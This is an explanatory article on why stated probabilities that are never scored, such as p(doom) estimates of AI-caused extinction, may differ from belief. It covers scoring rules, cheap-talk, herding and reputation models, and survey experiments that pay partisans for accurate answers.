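# Strategic and expressive reporting of probabilities that will never be scored

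## What an unscored probability is and why it may differ from belief

An unscored probability is one that someone states for an event but that nobody will ever check against the outcome. The event may be too far in the future, it may never be clear whether it happened, or it may leave nobody behind to check. Human extinction is the usual example. Researchers, company heads and commentators often give a probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, and their answers span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it is effectively zero.

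A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can count how often it rained on those days. A person's estimate that AI has a 30% chance of ending humanity can't be checked this way, because the outcome won't be known the next day and there are no repeated cases to count.

A person's *credence* is the probability they privately give to an event, and their *report* is the probability they state. Newspapers tend to write that a scientist "believes" there is a 20% chance of catastrophe when all anyone knows is that the scientist said 20%. The credence and the report may well be the same, but when a probability is unscored, the speaker faces no scoring penalty if they differ.

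### How a score makes honesty cheap

Forecasting contests usually grade people with the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 10%, the size of the estimate that people disputed in public in September 2026. If she reports 10%, her expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09. If she reports 30%, it is 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13. Reporting 1% also raises her expected loss, to about 0.098.

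In general, a forecaster with credence *c* who reports *r* has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *c*) + (*r* − *c*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when she reports exactly what she thinks. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the best strategy in such a contest as reporting one's best guess about the true answer. However, the penalty for a small departure is tiny. Reporting 12% with a credence of 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected loss, so a forecaster with some outside reason to shade her number might do it even in a contest.

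A probability that will never be checked against an outcome carries no scoring penalty, whether it is 1%, 10% or 90%, so any other motive can settle which number a person reports. Formal models describe this possibility in detail. People won't necessarily report something they don't believe, because most have other reasons to be truthful, such as conscience or the wish to be useful to whoever asked.

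In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. One group predicted checkable outcomes and was scored with a proper scoring rule. Another was scored on how well it predicted other forecasters' answers. A control group was not scored in either way. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. This is decent evidence that people forecast worse when they aren't scored, but less effort would explain the gap as well as less honesty would.

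### Why nobody can grade an extinction forecast

Putting a date on the question does not help much, because many of those who forecast extinction by 2100 will have died of ordinary causes before then. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. They can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best. A forecaster with a credence of 10% who cares only about losses she could live to see has an expected loss of 0.9 × *r*² when she reports a probability of *r*, which is smallest when she reports 0%. The scoring rule that otherwise encourages honesty now encourages false reassurance. Survival would not show that 10% was too high, either, since events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten and nobody can repeat the century to see how often extinction occurs.

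Researchers have looked for shorter-range questions to stand in for those that will never be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate scored forecasts on short-range questions. The two groups then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. Forecasts on those questions can be scored within a few years, but the 20% and the 0.12% remain unscored.

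The same institute had already run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated long-range and short-range threats for months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They consider this consistent with people looking for confirming evidence more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. That reading is reasonable, but someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive only after some decades would produce the same pattern. Even if they are right, people who search for confirming evidence may fully believe what they find.

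### What people mean by p(doom)

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the online "rationalist" community, whose members like to put probabilities on their opinions, and reached the newspapers in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, calls it a serious metric that researchers, policymakers and industry leaders now use, and adds that there is no standard method for calculating it.

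"Doom" also has no standard definition. Some people mean that every human dies. Others include the collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists further versions: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds a machine with general or superhuman intelligence. The last is a conditional probability, so someone who doubts that anyone will build such a machine can put it at 80% and still think extinction this century is unlikely.

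A comment under King's essay imagines two people who agree about the future but believe they are 85 points apart. Alice announces a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob announces 5%, meaning extinction, although he also considers disempowerment very likely and thinks it is worth accepting. Real figures can cause similar confusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. It also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose 10% to 25% refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Amodei's figure includes harm from what people and states might do with the technology. A reader who takes it as the probability of extinction from loss of control would misunderstand it, even though nobody misreported anything.

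A deeper difficulty is that a single number may describe quite different states of mind. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But the evidence positively supports a chance of only one in six, and it allows for a chance as high as four in six. Lohn applies this to an expert who says 25%. She may have weighed solid evidence and found that a quarter of it points to catastrophe, or she may have almost no evidence, with a tiny amount for catastrophe, three times as much against, and ignorance making up more than 99% of the picture. Only in the first case does she have a firm credence that a questioner could hope to uncover.

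### Five things a stated number may be

Suppose that a podcast host asks a researcher for her p(doom) and she says 20%.

She may be giving a considered belief. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an online essay, argues for taking such answers at face value, because most people have never met the arguments and can learn from an honest answer that the matter deserves attention, then ask why. Some people build their figure from separate estimates. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, says they constantly estimate the risk under particular assumptions, such as that AI systems scheme against their developers, or that a responsible company has a three-year lead.

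She may also have had no number until the host asked for one. The same post quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who refused an interviewer's request for a figure because he had little confidence in his answer and thought that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction from AI, objects that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully. Someone in that position may repeat a figure she has heard elsewhere, perhaps from a published poll of experts. Language models may do the same. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a large survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, but the models' median was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates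 fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The paper suggests that the models were probably echoing their training data, including published expert polls.

People can also use a number to express a feeling or an allegiance. Survey researchers speak of *expressive responding* when an answer fits a person's identity or attitude more closely than it fits what the person perceives. On this reading, someone who says "90%" roughly means "I am frightened, and you should be", and someone who says "zero" means "I am not one of those people". King, who labels his own essay "complete speculation", calls p(doom) a shibboleth of the community that worries about extinction. Yudkowsky likens its social role to "some sort of weird astrological sign", and Field notes that the online debate has sunk to name-calling between "doomers" and "accelerationists". All three know the scene well and may be right, but none of them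 measured how many of the stated probabilities are expressive.

A reported probability may also differ from belief because of *strategic reporting*, which means choosing a report for its effect on what others believe or do. Karger and colleagues, designing forecasting tournaments for existential risks, worried that a team might exaggerate how fast climate extremes are accelerating to win support for a carbon tax its members already favour. An AI researcher who wants regulation could similarly overstate p(doom), and an executive who opposes regulation could understate it.

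Finally, she may have adjusted a real belief to avoid disapproval, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. The direction of the adjustment depends on whose disapproval she fears. A researcher with a credence of 30% may say 10% in a department where colleagues regard extinction as science fiction, while someone with a credence of 2% may also say 10% among people who have built their careers around the danger. One commenter on the LessWrong post complains that people with high figures often advise ignoring anyone with a low one, and vice versa. Strategic reports can also be higher or lower than the real belief. A campaigner who privately thinks 60% might tell a minister 15%, for fear of sounding like a crank. So even if readers learned that people adjust their numbers, they could not tell from that alone whether published averages are too high or too low.

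The same "20%" can be several of these at once. The researcher might have a vague sense that the danger is serious, turn it into a round number on the spot, and pick 20% over 30% because the host looks sceptical. At most part of that is insincere. *Misreporting*, in the strict sense, means knowingly stating something other than one's belief, so a person who had no number in mind cannot have misreported it. A frightened person who says 90% may believe it at that moment. Someone who wants to influence people can also be honest, since she may publish her true credence because she hopes it will alarm them.

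### What evidence can reveal about a hidden number

Researchers cannot observe a person's credence directly and compare it with the reported probability. They have to infer the credence by changing something about the situation or by observing something other than the report.

Experimenters can pay people for accurate answers to factual questions. If the answers change, some of the unpaid ones were not best guesses. The cleanest experiments of this kind use political facts that can be checked. No experimenter can pay out on extinction, so applying the results to AI researchers relies on an analogy with partisans. Experimenters can also change a question's wording, response scale or accompanying examples. When a small change moves the answer a great deal, the respondent probably had no settled number, which suggests a guess but is little evidence about honesty. Comparing anonymous answers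 with public ones comes closest to detecting shading. Yet an anonymous respondent who expects to see the survey's average in the news still has a reason to push it, and two versions of a survey may attract different people. Surveys that ask researchers for their own view and their guess at their colleagues' views can show whether researchers misjudge opinion in their field, provided they answer the first question frankly.

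Formal models show which reports would serve a speaker's interests under given assumptions, but not how many speakers act on those interests. The public record of p(doom) figures shows who said what, when and to whom. If someone gives one number to a safety conference and another to shareholders, the difference is worth knowing only if both numbers refer to the same event, and often they do not.

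People's conduct does not by itself show whether they believe the probabilities they state. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, observed that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% in interviews while their companies kept developing AI. A person who sincerely holds a credence of 20% may keep building because he expects rivals to build anyway and thinks his own company will be more careful, or because he thinks the possible benefits justify the risk. To infer his credence from his conduct, an observer would need to know what he wants and what he thinks would happen if he stopped, which are about as hard to observe as the credence.

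## Models of what people report when no score will come

A short formula shows how a wish to influence people could pull a reported probability away from belief, and how a score or a conscience could hold it back. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *p* be a person's credence and *r* her report, and suppose she picks the *r* that maximises

*e*·*r* − (*s* + *c*)(*r* − *p*)²

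Here *e* is what she gains as her number rises, *s* is how much she cares about her score, and *c* is her private cost of lying. The squared term is the part of the Brier penalty that she controls, and the formula treats her conscience as working the same way, so that a large lie troubles her much more than a small one. Setting the derivative, *e* − 2(*s* + *c*)(*r* − *p*), to zero gives

*r* = *p* + *e* / (2(*s* + *c*))

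A campaigner has a credence of 10% and *e* = 0.2. In a contest with *s* = 1, she reports 20% if she has no conscience and about 17% if she has a conscience of *c* = 0.5. With the same conscience but no score, she reports 30%. With neither score nor conscience, she reports 100%, because nothing offsets the gain from a higher report.

A negative *e* produces understatement. An executive who loses investors as his reported probability rises might have *e* = −0.05. With the same credence and conscience, and no score, he reports 5%. At *e* = −0.2 the formula gives −10%, so he reports 0%, the lowest possible probability.

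If *e* is zero, anyone who cares even slightly about honesty reports her credence, whether or not it will be scored. The lack of a score matters only for people who would gain from reporting a different number, and how much it matters depends on the size of that gain relative to how much they care about honesty.

The squared penalty is less realistic for small probabilities. The unscored campaigner adds 20 points whatever she believes, so with a credence of 0.1% she would report 20.1%. The formula penalizes this no more than reporting 70% with a credence of 50%, although it overstates the danger about 200 times and many people would consider it a much worse lie.

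### Answers that cheer for a side

People can gain from reporting a number even if it influences no one. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) modelled survey respondents who enjoy giving the answer that flatters their party. They wanted to know how much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, is such cheerleading.

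Suppose a question has two possible answers, and everyone agrees which one flatters the Democrats. A Democratic respondent gets satisfaction from honesty equal to the probability that her answer is true, plus a bonus, *k*, if her answer flatters her party. If she thinks the Democratic answer has a probability *p* of being true, she gets *p* + *k* from choosing it and 1 − *p* from choosing the other. She therefore chooses the Democratic answer whenever *k* is at least 1 − 2*p*. If she thinks it only 30% likely to be true, she needs a *k* of at least 0.4.

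If the researchers pay an amount *I* for a correct answer, the threshold rises to (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*), which is 0.8 for *I* = 1. A respondent with *k* = 0.6 would then cheer for her party when unpaid and give her best guess when paid. But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, cheering doesn't reduce her chance of being correct, so the threshold is zero and she would cheer with or without payment.

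This makes it hard to interpret a gap that survives payment. The parties may sincerely disagree, some respondents may enjoy cheering more than they want the money, or respondents may not know the answer. Bullock and colleagues therefore added a payment for saying "don't know". In their example, a correct answer earns 1, while "don't know" earns 0.75 and gives the respondent another 0.5 in satisfaction from admitting ignorance. An evenly split respondent expects 1 + *k* from cheering and 1.25 from "don't know", so she now cheers only if *k* is above 0.25.

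For questions about extinction, researchers could pay only for "don't know", because that payment doesn't depend on the outcome. But people with firm beliefs would also say "don't know" to get the money, since in the same example it is worth 1.25, while an honest answer from someone who is completely certain is worth only 1.

The model suggests that people are most likely to cheer when they have little evidence for their own number. Someone whose 25% rests on almost no evidence, like the second of Lohn's two experts, gives up little honesty by reporting the number her friends like. The comparison with partisans is loose, though, because p(doom) is a number on a scale and people may disagree about which number makes their side look good. Some campaigners would think 90% shows commitment, and others would think it makes the movement look foolish.

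### Why an advocate's exact number tells a listener little

A speaker who wants to influence listeners has to consider that they may know about this motive. If everybody knew that the campaigner adds 20 points, they could subtract 20. The reporting formula does not account for this.

In some models, listeners can verify whatever they hear, so speakers can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with the approach pioneered by Crawford and Sobel (1982) in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which the speaker can say anything without direct penalty and the listener can't check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. Cheap-talk models suit p(doom) better because nobody can inspect another person's credence.

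Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest case in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides from MIT. The speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of catastrophe that the evidence supports. The listener knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the speaker, the listener chooses an action on the same scale, such as how strictly to regulate, and loses the square of the gap between the action and the true number. The speaker wants the action to exceed the true number by a fixed amount *b*, her bias, which both of them know.

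Suppose the speaker's bias *b* is 0.1 and the listener believes every number he hears. A speaker who knows the probability is 0.2 will then say 0.3. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1, she will say 0.4, and if he subtracts 0.2, she will say 0.5. She adds back whatever discount he applies, along with her bias, so no fixed discount recovers the true probability.

The speaker can still tell the listener roughly where the number lies. Suppose she has only two messages, "low" and "high", and says "low" when the number is below some cut-off. The listener picks the middle of the lower range when he hears "low" and the middle of the upper range when he hears "high". For her to use the messages as he expects, she must be indifferent between them when the number is exactly at the cut-off. This makes the cut-off 0.3. The listener then picks either 0.15 or 0.65, and a speaker who knows the number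 is 0.3 wants him to pick 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third message is impossible because the condition for indifference requires each range to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Three ranges would have to be at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8 long, which adds up to more than the whole scale. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven messages are possible, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the speaker can't convey anything. There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker and she, knowing this, talks at random.

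When a known advocate says 47%, a listener who understands her motives should hear "high" and pay little attention to the exact figure. If her bias is upward, he learns more from a low number than from a high one, because "low" narrows the possibilities to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. If the speaker wants to play the danger down, the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and a high number is more informative.

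The advocate's bias also hurts her. If she could commit to telling the truth, her average loss would be 0.01, because the action would always be 0.1 lower than she would like. In the two-message equilibrium, her average loss is about 0.04, because the listener often acts on a poor estimate.

The model doesn't require anyone to see the outcome, so it applies unchanged to unscored probabilities. Its other assumptions are more doubtful. Real listeners rarely know a speaker's bias, and they don't start out thinking that 5% and 95% are equally likely. The model also assumes that the speaker wants to exaggerate only moderately. If she always wants the highest possible action, like the campaigner who won't be scored and doesn't mind lying, her report conveys nothing.

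The pure cheap-talk model also assumes that the advocate doesn't mind lying. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a second kind of message in which misreporting is penalized, and found that the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the penalty becomes small. A weak dislike of lying would therefore not make an advocate's exact number much more reliable, but a strong one might.

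Asking several experts can, in theory, produce honest reports when they all know the same true number. A listener who hears two different numbers then knows that someone has lied and can respond in a way both speakers dislike. But AI experts disagree sincerely, so a listener who punished disagreement would mostly punish honest people.

### Speakers who want to look well informed

Some speakers care more about seeming knowledgeable than about what the listener does. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this can lead managers to copy each other and ignore what they privately know.

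In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to make an investment. Each has a private hint about whether it will pay off. Smart managers get informative hints and dumb ones get noise, but no manager knows which he is. Employers judge both managers by their choices and by the profit. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers' hints tend to agree, even when they are wrong. If the second manager contradicts the first, employers therefore think it more likely that both are dumb, so he copies the first manager's choice.

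Ottaviani and Sørensen's (2000) comment, also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd without this last assumption. Suppose everyone starts by giving the investment a 60% chance of paying, and hints are right 70% of the time. The first manager invests, which reveals that his hint was good and raises the chance to 78%. The second manager has a bad hint, which brings the chance back to 60%. He still expects the investment to pay and wants to be seen to be right, so he invests too, and onlookers learn nothing from his choice.

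In both versions the employers eventually see the profit. When no outcome arrives, people can't gain a reputation by being right, but they can still gain one by agreeing, because well-informed people agree with each other more often than guessers do. The model can be extended to this case with Bayes' rule. If half of all experts are smart, with hints that are right 90% of the time, the rest are guessing, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, then the first expert's answer affects how the second is judged. After the first says "yes", an audience that trusts the second to be honest should raise its estimate of the probability that she is smart from 50% to 57% if she agrees, and lower it to 40% if she doesn't. If she cares only about looking smart, she will therefore agree whatever her hint was.

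A respected researcher who states a p(doom) early could influence what others report for years, because no outcome will show that those who followed were wrong. This requires their audience to respect the researcher too and to treat agreement as a sign of competence.

### Forecasters who hug the consensus and forecasters who run from it

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) studies forecasters who choose a number on a continuous scale, as people do when they give a p(doom). *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two theories in that paper into one model. Each forecaster has a private signal about some quantity, such as next year's economic growth, but doesn't know how good that signal is. All forecasters share the same public information.

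Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, a forecaster's private signal points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 4%. If the market expects honesty, it will infer from this that her signal was 6%. But she expects growth to be 4%, so she expects her signal to look two points off when the figures come out. To look more accurate, she wants the market to think her signal was 4%. She therefore forecasts 3%, as an honest forecaster with that signal would, which makes her forecast less accurate.

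Once people in the market understand this, they will stop taking her number at face value. In the resulting equilibrium, she can credibly convey whether her signal was above or below the consensus, but not by how much. The outcome is much like Crawford and Sobel's, even though this forecaster doesn't want to push anyone's opinion up or down.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but the experiment also produced two patterns that standard theory does not predict. The people who judged the reporters could check each report against the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when nobody can check.

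Marinovic and colleagues argue that if nobody could ever observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat what everybody already expected. If the outcome will eventually be observed, a forecaster has some reason to use her private signal, because it helps her get closer to the truth. Without an observable outcome, a departure from the consensus only suggests that her signal was noisy.

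The prediction reverses if forecasters know how good their information is. The better their information, the more reason they have to stray from the consensus, so an extreme number becomes a sign of expertise, and forecasters exaggerate to appear expert. Marinovic and colleagues describe an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole in which managers exaggerate for this reason. The market in that model judges managers only by their actions, never by the outcome, so the model is unusually close to the situation of someone stating a p(doom).

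Even without an outcome, a wish to look well informed could push people towards the consensus or away from it, depending on whether they think they know more than their peers. A researcher who has worked on AI risk for 20 years may well think so. The models also assume that everybody starts from the same public expectation, but published views on AI extinction are so far apart that it isn't clear which number a cautious forecaster would repeat.

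Contests can also reward exaggeration. Suppose only the forecaster closest to the truth wins, and has to share the prize with anyone equally close. The forecaster with a signal of 6% is most likely to win if she says 4%. But the other forecasters also lean towards the public figure of 2%, so she would share the prize with fewer people if she moved further from it. Going slightly above 4% hardly reduces her chance of winning and noticeably increases her share of the prize. With a very large number of contestants, she forecasts about 4.5% in the equilibrium of Marinovic and colleagues' model.

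This theory depends on an outcome more than any of the others, because without one nobody wins, so it can't explain an exaggerated p(doom). Someone might still give a striking number to get on television, but that reward comes immediately, regardless of who turns out to be right. That motive belongs in the reporting formula, as part of *e*.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Listeners also judge whether a speaker is on their side. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action to protect her influence.

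In the model, an adviser speaks to a decision maker about two separate questions, one after the other. Each question has two possible answers, initially equally likely, and the adviser has imperfect evidence about which is right. She may be honest, with exactly the decision maker's goals, or biased, always wanting him to lean the same way, and he doesn't know which. After acting on her first piece of advice, he sees the right answer and revises his opinion of her.

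Suppose a minister consults an adviser about a danger from AI and thinks she is as likely to be honest as biased. An honest adviser reports what her evidence indicates, which is right three times in four, and a biased adviser says "dangerous" whatever the evidence. If she says "dangerous" and turns out to be right, his estimate that she is honest falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased adviser would certainly have said the same and an honest one might not have. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 20%. If she says "safe", he becomes certain that she is honest, even if she turns out to be wrong.

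If no outcome ever arrives, "dangerous" lowers his estimate to 33% and "safe" still raises it to 100%. The adviser still faces the full penalty for giving the suspect answer, and she loses only the partial credit she would have earned by being right. The rest of the argument also holds. An honest adviser who cares enough about being heard next time will start saying "safe" even when her evidence points to danger. This makes "dangerous" look even worse, so biased advisers also begin to avoid it. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, the first piece of advice conveys no information.

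Fear for one's reputation can also help by restraining a biased adviser, and Morris finds that the decision maker may end up better or worse off overall. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) finds that in some circumstances unbiased experts also take the "politically incorrect" position to protect their reputations, so reporting a politically incorrect probability does not prove that an expert is being candid either.

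Some of the conditions that would keep an adviser honest require an outcome or a later check on her evidence. If her evidence were perfect, the decision maker could treat any wrong answer as proof of bias. If she could later show him what evidence she had seen, he could catch her lying. Neither is possible with a forecast of extinction, which rests largely on judgement. Conscience could keep her honest without an outcome, and Morris thinks an adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake would be easier to tell apart from a biased one.

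If the minister instead suspected the adviser of playing down the danger, as he might with an executive at an AI company, she would have reason to raise her number. When listeners suspect some advisers of one bias and some of the other, honest advisers can tell the truth as long as there are only two possible answers. With a wider range, Morris expects answers to cluster in the middle. People can give any percentage as their P(doom), and both suspicions are common, so some may choose a middling figure partly to avoid being taken for a doomer or an accelerationist.

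## Survey experiments that pay or ask partisans to be accurate

For two decades, political scientists have tried to find out how much of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions reflects real differences in belief. They have a major advantage over anyone who studies p(doom) because they can look up the right answer and pay people for giving it.

### Paying for correct answers

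Bullock and colleagues tested their model of cheerleading in two experiments. In October 2008 they asked 626 people in a national internet survey, 419 of whom identified as Democrats or Republicans, twelve questions on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. About half of the respondents were not paid for correct answers. The rest earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer, worth about 17 cents on reasonable assumptions. Everyone had 20 seconds per question, which left little time to look up answers. To check for cheating, the researchers used two obscure questions, on the price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence. Paid respondents did no better on these than unpaid ones.

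The researchers scored each answer from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic). On the eight questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed, the gap between them was 0.118. Payment cut the gap by 55%, to 0.053.

In 2012 they recruited 795 partisans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants answered by moving a slider and were paid either a flat fee or between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The partisan gap was 0.145 with the flat fee and 0.058 with payment for accuracy, a fall of 60%. On the question about the change in unemployment under Bush, this amounts to narrowing the gap from 0.9 percentage points to 0.4.

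Another group could also earn a smaller sum by choosing "don't know". They did so for 48% of the questions, and the partisan gap shrank to 0.028, about 80% less than with the flat fee. For some people in this group, "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so a random guess had a one-in-five chance of being right, and anyone who could rule out part of the scale would earn more on average by guessing. Yet 46% of the answers at this rate were "don't know". Some people may have preferred certain money to a gamble, but many must have had very little idea of the answer. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, report that people chose "don't know" only 15% of the time when it was available but earned them nothing.

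Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, used a different measure in two nationally representative surveys. They asked about economic facts, such as the price of gas and the size of the federal debt, and paid some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They counted how often people's errors favoured their own party and subtracted how often the errors favoured the other one. According to Bullock and Lenz, payment reduced the difference from 12 percentage points to 6. Asking people to be accurate, without paying them, worked as well as offering them $2.

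In the 2004 survey, Prior and colleagues told respondents that many people don't know the answers and encouraged them to guess every time. This probably drew answers from people who would otherwise have skipped the question. Someone with no idea about the federal debt may have little to base a guess on except her opinion of the president.

In 2019 Bullock and Lenz counted nine experiments of this general kind, six of which had cut partisan differences by at least half. They tentatively suggested that partisan motives might account for at least half of the gap, since larger payments might have reduced it further.

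### Photographs of two crowds

Paying people to be accurate can show that their answers change, but not whether they knew the truth beforehand. Schaffner and Luks asked a question that almost no one could get wrong through ignorance. After Donald Trump claimed in 2017 that his inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's, although photographs plainly showed the opposite, they showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which contained more people.

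About 15% of Republicans chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Bullock and Lenz give figures by vote, which are 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. Answering the question doesn't require memory, so biased recall can't easily explain the difference. Careless clicks should be about equally common in both parties, so subtracting the Democrats' 4% leaves roughly 11% of Republicans who probably gave an answer they knew to be false.

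The other 85% of Republicans chose the right photograph, although some of them may not have recognised the two crowds and so had no reason to give a partisan answer. Bullock and Lenz doubt that people often misreport their beliefs in this way, because doing so requires being confident of one answer while giving another, and on most political facts people aren't confident of any answer.

### The average across 44 studies

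Later experiments have found smaller effects. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reviewed the whole literature before designing his own study. Raw data are available from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19% of the response scale when nothing encouraged respondents to be accurate or honest, and about 14% when something did. This is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with more than half in the early payment experiments.

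Payment reduced the gap by a similar number of points in both results. In the 2008 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, it cut a gap of about 12 points by 6.5. In the pooled data, it cut the gap by about 6 points, but the starting gap was larger, so the fall was only about a third. The average over all methods is lower still because it includes honesty requests and other treatments that usually have less effect than money.

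The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the fall in the partisan gap in the 2008 experiment. Bullock and colleagues dropped questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ, then compared paid answers with those same unpaid answers. Chance will have widened some of the remaining gaps, so part of the apparent effect of payment may be those gaps returning to their normal size. The 2012 experiment largely avoided this problem because the researchers selected questions using answers people gave before they were offered money.

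Individual results vary widely. Of 48 estimates of how a treatment changed the gap between the parties, 39 show a fall, but only 20 are statistically significant. The evidence is strongest on topics such as economic conditions, guns and immigration, and weakest on COVID-19, dating preferences and what people think the other party's members are like. Researchers tended to use different methods for different topics, so it is hard to tell whether the topic or the method explains the variation.

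Democrats and Republicans still agree on a lot, even with the full gap of 19%. If most Democrats think one quantity is high and another is low, most Republicans usually do too. The correlation between the two parties' average answers to each question was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, even though researchers had picked the questions because they expected partisans to disagree.

### Other ways to catch an insincere answer

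Payment has the largest average effect of the commonly used methods, but it can change answers without making them more sincere. People may look up the answers. If members of both parties do so, the gap between them shrinks even if nobody was insincere, although in much of the data cheating by one party partly cancels cheating by the other. People may also report what they think the researcher believes. Someone who is sure that official unemployment figures are fake can still give the official figure to earn a dollar. For this reason, researchers who pay for answers usually ask about facts with an agreed source.

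Honesty requests avoid both problems. The researcher asks people to say what they really believe, or to pledge to do so, and participants earn nothing by looking up answers or pleasing the researcher. But people can easily ignore a request. In nine studies, such requests reduced the partisan gap by about 2 points on average, compared with about 6 for payment.

Another method assumes that people sometimes use a survey question to express an opinion it doesn't ask about. A diner who loved the food but hated the service may give the food a low rating if the restaurant asks only about food, but rate it fairly if he can complain about the service first. Political scientists similarly let partisans express the other opinion first. For example, partisans tend to rate supporters of the other party as less physically attractive. Yair and Huber found that this difference shrank when people could first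 rate the person's values.

Asking the unasked question also reduces partisan gaps by about 2 points on average, but only one of the five articles that used the method gives consistent evidence of expressive responding. The researcher has to guess correctly what people want to express. Even then, the extra question may bring new considerations to mind or clarify what the original question meant, and either could change an honest answer.

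List experiments let people respond to a sensitive statement without revealing their individual answers. Each person in one group sees several statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. A person's count reveals their answer if they agree with all or none of the statements, so researchers choose statements that few people would accept or reject together. The method also needs large samples. None of the list experiments in the pooled data gives clear evidence of expressive responding.

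Two more methods are convincing but rarely possible. Researchers can use an *implausible belief*, one so obviously false that they can assume nobody holds it, as with the inauguration photographs. Very few political beliefs are that implausible. With *external validation*, researchers compare answers with records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. Many Republicans whose records showed that they usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Some may have forgotten, but forgetting is unlikely to explain the answers of people who had voted the same way in four elections running.

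### Claims that people keep making when it costs them

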